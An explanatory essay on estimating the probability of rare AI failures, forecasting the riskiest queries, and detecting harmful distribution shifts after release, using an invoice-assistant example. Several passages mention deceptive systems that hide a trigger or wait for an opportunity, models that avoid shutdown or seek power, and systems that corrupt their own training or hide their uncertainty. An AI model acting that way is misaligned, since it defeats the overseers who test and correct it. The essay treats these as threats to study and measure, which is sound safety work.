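The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Its illustration is a catastrophe that happens only if 20 features inside a model are active at once. If each feature is active in one run out of 100, and the features are independent, the probability is

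(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

A tester can measure each feature's frequency in a few thousand runs without ever seeing the features together. Moderate measurement errors do little harm. If every frequency were 10% higher than measured, the result would be only 6.7 times as large.

A mistake about independence matters far more. If the features always occur in pairs, the probability is 10⁻²⁰. If a hidden cause, present in one run in a million, activates all 20 features together, the probability of catastrophe rises to one in a million, but each feature is still active in almost exactly 1% of runs. The correlation between any two features is then about 0.0001, while random variation in the correlation measured from 100,000 runs is about 0.003. A test of that size could not detect the hidden cause, and a system that deliberately waits for an opportunity might contain such a cause.

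The Center's basic method starts with a simple description of the network's input distribution, such as the average of each number in the input and how those numbers vary together. It uses this to calculate the best description of the same kind for the next layer, and repeats the step until it reaches the output of a program that detects catastrophic actions. The final description gives the probability that the detector would raise an alarm.

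The Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because a description of one layer's values omits how the network computed them. In its example, a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function of the input in two successive layers, then checks whether the results match, which they always do. But a method that cannot follow the function treats the results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. If a network caused a catastrophe whenever 40 such checks all succeeded, it would cause one on every run, but the method would estimate the probability at about one in a trillion.

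Describing the whole network at once would avoid this problem but create another. If the description includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to fail checks it always passes. If it includes only possible combinations, it cannot express reasonable uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of N inputs triggers a catastrophe and a 50% chance that none does, and nobody can tell which. A sensible estimate of the catastrophe's probability is 1/(2N). A description limited to possible activations can give a positive probability only if the bad input exists, so a method that cannot establish that it exists will generally have to estimate the probability as zero.

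Computing exact probabilities is also infeasible in general, because it is at least as hard as problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The Center instead hopes for estimates that use all the information that went into training the model. If a catastrophe requires 100 conditions, each with a chance of 7/8, assuming they are independent gives a probability of about 1.6 in a million. That estimate is reasonable if the conditions were picked at random, but not if training selected conditions that tend to be true together.

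Finally, an estimate that is accurate for the test distribution may be wrong once the system is in use. The Center suggests broadening the distribution by adding noise to training inputs or using the output of a program that generates attacks. The estimate would have to draw on the system's own knowledge of what it will encounter to cover a trigger that only a deceptive system knows about, and nobody yet has a reliable way to extract that knowledge.

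### Which method is more accurate

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with calculations from activations. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, including random English words and random pieces of computer code. Each method estimated the probability that the model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which they knew from billions of runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times.

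The main activation-based method takes the model's last internal state for each of n random inputs and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, including those from different inputs, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. The full budget gives 4.3 billion combinations. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated, but the method also assumes they are independent, which is a stronger condition.

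Both importance sampling methods did better than this one. One chooses each input token separately and did best on the smaller models, while the other accounts for interactions between tokens and did best on the larger ones. A simpler activation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely improved on guessing the same probability every time.

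Importance sampling must also fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen value, so a search would estimate that value's probability as zero, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. They also remain interested in estimates based on activations because training a model to lower them could reduce failures that no search had found, whereas training it to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

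*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a reassessment from July 2026, shows that the best method depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton had used this measure, in which p is the true probability and q the estimate:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often produces one because it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in a real test. The new study replaces the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

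The study also introduces a method that applies step-by-step splitting to activations instead of prompts. It starts with ordinary activations and moves them in stages towards the region where the model would output the target token. This avoids the independence assumption but relies on a fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the distribution that real inputs produce.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model might cause a catastrophe may prefer overestimates, but someone deciding which of many alarms to investigate probably won't.

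### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use a small set of queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger future set. They rely on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. These probabilities vary between queries even if no query in a test has produced a harmful answer, and the highest of them tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

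The first step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the top 0.1% and the tenth highest represents the top 1%. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, they read off the score the line gives for the top 0.001%.

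Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the test) |
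| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

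The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. That baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

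Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 queries.

| Quantity | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
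|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, although the answers may not match what a model would do in practice.

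The method assumes that the riskiest queries in the test follow the same smooth pattern as the far riskier ones that come later. This might hold for an assistant that misreads smudged invoices, if more smudging gradually makes an error more likely. It does not hold for the krónur error. Invoices in other currencies may have low elicitation probabilities that lie on a line, but a krónur invoice has an elicitation probability of 1, which no line through the others would predict. More generally, the method cannot predict a conditional failure if its trigger is missing from the test and other inputs give no sign of it.

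The method also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

A forecast can use Angell and colleagues' estimates of the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of the fixed harmful sentence. The team tested this kind of forecast on their 7,725 reworded queries, estimating risks on 30% of them and predicting the highest risk among the rest. They applied the formula for the probability of at least one failure in many runs to the share of queries above a risk threshold. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the team split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original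 question would have had versions in both groups.

### Forecasts and rates after release

In all these experiments, researchers check an estimate against a larger sample from a distribution they chose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, instead compares forecasts with what models did after release. To sample directly from realistic inputs, the researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its reply, and have the new model write another. They count the unwanted replies, then repeat the count on real conversations once the new model is in use.

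According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their forecasts before they could see any usage data, so they could not choose, even unintentionally, an analysis that fit the outcome.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time among categories whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation also predicted the size of the new rate better than assuming the previous rate in eight of 11 such categories, but in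 only three of nine that changed less. The previous rate is a good estimate when little changes, but developers don't know beforehand which categories those will be.

Conversations with an old model differ somewhat from those a new model would have, because the new model's earlier replies would have been different and users might have responded differently to them. The OpenAI researchers measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun and in conversations that GPT-5.4 had begun, then comparing the rates of unwanted replies. Models that use tools are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation, which the simulation has to reproduce.

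People outside the company can rarely make such comparisons because user conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually cannot share them with academics or safety organisations. Outside testers therefore have to choose a substitute distribution, and the experiments with surrogates show how much that choice can change an estimate.

The simulation also cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The krónur error, at one in a million, would be below that limit. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour just below the limit would still occur about 12,500 times a day.

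## Deciding whether a failure came from a shift

Suppose the assistant paid all 100,000 test invoices correctly, but an accountant later finds a wrong payment in use. Before the developers ask whether the distribution has changed, they have to settle which process they take as P, what they count as a failure, and how many runs the test and the period of use each contained. The definition of a failure and the chance of noticing one have to be the same in the test and in use. If the accountant catches every wrong payment but the test checker would have caught only half, the test counts as only 50,000 runs.

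### An exact test

Let n be the number of test runs, m the number of runs in use and k the number of failures, all of them in use. If nothing has changed, each failure falls in use with probability m/(n + m), as in the limit for exchangeable runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all k of them do is

(m/(n + m))^k

A small value means that the clean test would be unlikely if nothing had changed. Przyborowski and Wilenski published this statistical test in 1940. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) gives the general version, which allows failures in both testing and use and uses the binomial distribution. The developers do not need to know the failure probability, because it affects the number of failures but not how they divide between testing and use.

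| Failures in use | Runs in use | Chance that all fall in use if nothing changed | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 99.0% | None |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 90.5% | None |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) | Strong |

After a clean test of 100,000 runs, the company would need 302 failures in 10 million runs of use to bring the chance that they would all fall in use without a shift below 5%. With 100,000 runs of use, it would need only five. A single failure can also be evidence of a shift if it comes early enough. Without a shift, one failure somewhere in the test or the first 5,263 runs of use would have less than a 5% chance of falling in use.

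The first two cases are not evidence against a shift either. If the failure rate had risen a thousandfold, all ten failures would also have occurred in use, so that outcome is only 1.1 times as likely with the increase as without it. In the third case, it is about 1,000 times as likely. A developer who gave such an increase a 1% chance beforehand, and otherwise expected no change, should now give it about 91%. The probability that nothing changed is then about 9%, not the 0.1% in the table. The size of the change remains uncertain, because ten failures are only enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least 2.9 times what it was.

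Przyborowski and Wilenski gave the example of a buyer of clover seed. A sample taken from the sack before shipping contained no weed seeds, and an equal sample taken on arrival contained three. If the rate of weed seeds had not changed, the chance that all three would fall in the second sample is 12.5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson report 25% because they also count the opposite result, three seeds before shipping and none on arrival. They show that the conditional test is too cautious with small counts and offer an alternative that gives 8.8% here.

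Software can also give different p-values for the same data. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, compares two failures in 17,877 with ten in 20,000. The standard function in the statistics program R gives a p-value of 4.2%, while doubling the smaller tail, as Krishnamoorthy and Thomson do, gives 6.1%. If a developer shuts a system down when the p-value is 5% or lower, the decision would depend on which convention the software uses.

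### Clusters, hindsight and low power

Ten wrong payments in 100,000 runs are strong evidence of a shift only if they are ten separate events. If all ten come from one Icelandic supplier's annual batch, they count as one event, which had a 50% chance of happening during use rather than training.

The test also assumes that the developers chose the failure event before they saw where the failures fell. Suppose they keep a list of 1,000 kinds of minor error, each of which has occurred ten times, and there have been as many runs in use as in testing. Even if no error became more likely in use, the chance that all ten errors of a given kind occurred in use is one in 1,024. The chance that this happened for at least one kind on the list is 62%, and that is the kind people will report. The safest remedy is to use the first failures to describe the event and count only later runs. The developers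 must also include every round of testing. If they ran twenty rounds and kept only the clean one, the other nineteen and their failures belong in the comparison.

The hardest limit to get around is low power, meaning that the statistical test often misses real changes. Suppose the failure probability is one in a million in testing and one in 100,000 in use. With a million runs in each setting, the developers expect one failure in testing and ten in use, and the statistical test detects the increase about 84% of the time at the 5% level. With 100,000 runs in each, it detects the increase about 0.3% of the time. More runs in use cannot make up for too few in testing. With 100,000 runs in testing and 10 million in use, the developers would have about 100 failures in use, but they would need 302 to detect the increase.

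Smaller changes take far more data to detect. In an example from Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, an aircraft component fails four times per 100 flying hours in one fleet and twice in the other. A test needs 2,026 hours from the first fleet and 1,013 from the second, or about 100 failures altogether, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For the invoice assistant, detecting a rise in the failure rate from one in a million to two in a million would take about 41 million runs in use and 20 million in testing. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) similarly concludes that, in a different kind of test, the effective sample size depends mainly on the number of rare cases, not the total number of observations.

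### Why shift detectors can miss the change that matters

Since failures are scarce, developers might prefer to look for a shift in the inputs, which are plentiful. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly*, using images they had altered in various ways. With 1,000 images, the best method detected the shift 84% of the time when they had altered every image and 54% of the time when they had altered only 10%. With 10,000 images, 10% of them altered, it detected the shift 66% of the time.

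The Reykjavik office changes only 0.1% of the invoices. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of the tests in that study, measures the largest gap between two samples in the share of values below any given cutoff. With 100,000 invoices in each sample, the gap has to exceed about 0.6 percentage points to count as significant, but the new krónur invoices can produce a gap of at most 0.1 points, whichever number the developers compare. They would need about 3.7 million invoices in each sample for a gap that small to be significant. Counting invoices by currency would reveal the change at once, since about 100 would be in krónur where there had been none, but nobody had a particular reason to do that before the first failure.

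Detectors can also flag shifts that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that researchers treat as one random sample. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which does not harm a classifier. In a set of photographed objects, the tests correctly detected that the new pictures were taken from different angles, but the classifier's accuracy again did not fall.

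To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they train a second program, a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. A person labels the inputs it classifies as new with the most confidence, and the developers check how the original model does on those. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 inputs. The method is promising for the Reykjavik case because krónur invoices are among the few that look unlike anything in the test. But the developers would have to hide the dates first, or the classifier would learn only to separate old from new by date.

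Another approach is to monitor the errors themselves. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore benign shifts, and that developers should be able to check it continuously without getting more false alarms. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test every day will eventually get a false alarm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously.

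Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on this method. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average loss since release > upper bound on the loss under P + tolerance

A program labels most of the data to reduce the number of true labels needed, and a small set of true labels corrects the program's bias. The guarantee on false alarms holds however accurate the program is.

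Such monitors suit losses that are common enough to measure. With the simplest upper bound in the paper, 100,000 clean runs only limit the failure rate to 0.39% at 95% confidence. The Reykjavik office raises the rate to 0.1%, which is below that limit, so no alarm would be due however long the monitor ran. The rule of three gives a far tighter limit of 0.003%, and a monitor using it could eventually detect the change. But detection is slower because the monitor averages over all runs since release. If the office opens after a million runs, the average failure rate 100,000 runs later is still only about 0.01%.

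Monitors that use no true labels have a further weakness, because they must rely on estimates of the error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024), for example, uses such estimates to look for changes in the distribution of errors. An estimator trained on the test data, which contained no krónur invoices, has no basis for predicting errors on them.

### From the failing input to the cause

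Statistics can show that something changed, but developers usually learn more from the failing invoice. They can start by running it again, perhaps 100 times, on both the current version of the assistant and the version they tested. If it fails every time on both, the flaw was there all along and depends on the input. If it passes every time on both, the failure was probably random or depended on something the log did not record. If it fails only on the current version, the system has changed, and the inputs may be unchanged.

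That last possibility is easy to forget, but real investigations often find that it was the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a month of worse answers from its model Claude to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. In 2026 users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied because three unrelated product changes had each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the API, through which other companies' software uses the models directly, was unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in the product rather than the model. The conditional test would have correctly flagged these cases as changes, but a search for a shift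 in the inputs would have found nothing useful.

If the tested version fails too, the developers can estimate how probable the input was under P by searching old invoices, without running the assistant. If an archive of 20 million invoices contains 20 in krónur, those made up about one in a million. If it contains none, the rule of three puts their share below one in 6.7 million, but that doesn't show whether their probability under P was above zero.

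Before searching, however, the developers need to know which feature of the invoice matters. They can look for a condition that all the failing runs share and the passing runs lack. Ten failures will share many features by chance, such as a supplier whose name begins with a vowel, so the developers should test each candidate by changing it alone. If the assistant pays an invoice correctly in euros but wrongly after they change only the currency to krónur, the currency is the cause.

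The failure rate then splits into two factors:

failure rate = share of krónur invoices × failure rate on krónur invoices

Leaving out all other failures, this was 0.000001 × 1 before the office opened and 0.001 × 1 afterwards. Only the first factor changed, so the cause was reweighting. A change in the second factor would point to a changed system or to a concept shift, as with the "kr" invoices.

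### Matching the response to the cause

| Finding | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure rate, more runs | Exposure | Lower the failure probability, make fewer runs, or make each failure less costly |
| Trigger possible before, now more common | Reweighting | Collect new examples or give more weight to old ones |
| Trigger impossible before | Support change | Abstain or restrict use until examples exist |
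| Tested version passes, current version fails | Changed system | Restore the old version or repair the new one |

When failures come from exposure rather than a shift, the expected damage is the number of runs times the probability of failure times the damage per failure, so halving any one of these halves the expected damage. A second check that stops nine out of ten wrong payments reduces the expected number from 10 to 1. That is enough if a wrong payment is a nuisance, but not if it is a catastrophe, because the chance of at least one is still 63%.

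Under reweighting, ordinary use supplies the missing data. The first 100,000 runs after the office opens bring in about 100 krónur invoices, far more than the old test data could provide. The developers could instead give each of the 20 krónur invoices in the archive 1,000 times its usual weight in training, but the assistant would then learn from at most 20 suppliers' bills. A slower release helps little, because there is an even chance of a wrong payment within the first 693 runs.

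Reweighting can't help with a new currency, because the training data has no examples of it. The assistant can instead abstain and send any invoice in a currency not on its tested list to a person. If one invoice in 1,000 is in the new currency, that person handles about 100 of every 100,000 invoices and can return the results as training data. The rule is easy to apply because the currency is visible on the invoice. There is no similar list to check against for a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave.

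### Retraining when no single mistake is costly

Developers who can tolerate some failures may be able to skip most of this diagnosis. In *low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. He argues that shift is then no longer a separate problem. When the inputs change, the system does badly until developers retrain it on the new inputs, but the decisions it makes in that period matter little, even taken together.

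In the Reykjavik case, suppose retraining takes effect after 100,000 runs. The company will have made about 100 wrong payments by then, compared with 10,000 if it runs the assistant 10 million times without retraining. The developers can retrain it without having foreseen the office or understanding the flaw.

Christiano also states the goal formally. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with them, and T the total number of decisions. (This k is a delay, not a count of failures.) The system should do as well as an aligned model to within a loss on the order of

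ρ · k · √T

Ignoring a constant, the bound is a fraction k/√T of the worst possible loss, ρT. With T = 10 million decisions and a delay of k = 100, that is about 3%. If the delay is more than about 3,200 decisions, the bound exceeds the worst possible loss and so guarantees nothing, although the company in the example does well with a delay of 100,000. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for ordinary gradient training only when the loss function is convex (shaped like a bowl), and the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

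The argument depends on a good training objective, which he regards as the main remaining difficulty. If nobody recognises a payment as wrong, it never enters the training data as an error. He warns that a low-stakes world could therefore still be very dangerous, because it could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. One commenter under the post thinks existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, but admits that there is no formal proof.

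None of this covers irreversible failures. The bound grows in proportion to ρ, and assurance that the system will improve after the first hundred failures is worthless if a single failure is a disaster. The definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because retraining would come too late.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same limit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady after release. The paper says the argument fails in high-stakes contexts, where developers can no longer rely on such training and shift becomes a problem again. It suggests applying similar techniques to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

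### Caution in unfamiliar situations

If developers cannot learn from a disaster after it happens, the system has to avoid it the first time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and see what works. The usual guarantee is that the average shortfall per step, called average regret, goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A system could meet this guarantee with √T disasters, or about 3,200 in 10 million steps.

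They instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. By this measure, a failure rate of one in a million is far too high for 10 million runs, even if it looks good on average. They want the system's total chance of catastrophe to get arbitrarily close to a human mentor's, while the system asks the mentor for help less and less often.

In general, any algorithm that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. An algorithm can avoid this if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that a system could learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The proof also needs an assumption called local generalisation, that what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as good in the current one. An Icelandic and a Danish invoice for "kr 5,000" look almost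 the same but need very different payments, so the assumption helps only if some way of describing the two invoices puts them far apart.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut turns this into a research agenda. He argues that shift is inevitable in the real world, because no training can cover every situation and the right action is unclear in some of them. His example is a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training determines whether breaking the vase is bad. People cannot supervise every action of every system, so the system should detect unfamiliar situations, then ask for help or do something safe.

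Unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers move it, the trained agent runs past it to the wall. Plaut's team let the agent hand over to a mentor when it seemed uncertain, and the more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most probable action has a low probability, and under the other it asks with a fixed chance at every step, so the longer it is stuck, the more likely it is to have asked. Plaut concedes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm.

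He also considers the objection that a misaligned system would hide its uncertainty and not ask for help. He agrees that it probably would, but argues that asking for help belongs in training, where it can make the system unsure of its objective and so give it a reason to ask. He does not offer it as a way to catch a system that is already misaligned.

Plaut leaves most privacy problems out of the agenda, along with harm caused by interactions between systems that are each safe alone. He also excludes failures that were already present in training, whether the developers noticed them and left them unfixed or missed them because they were rare. The last group includes the krónur error as long as the mix of invoices stays the same.

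However, the remedy can help in more cases than the agenda claims. An assistant that asks about any currency it has rarely seen would catch the krónur error even without a shift, because the input is unfamiliar either way. But if it also refers 1% of ordinary invoices to a person, 10 million runs would produce about 100,000 needless questions. Over those runs, asking would prevent 10 wrong payments before the Reykjavik office opens, or 10,000 after. It would not prevent random failures, because an invoice the assistant misreads at random looks like all the others.
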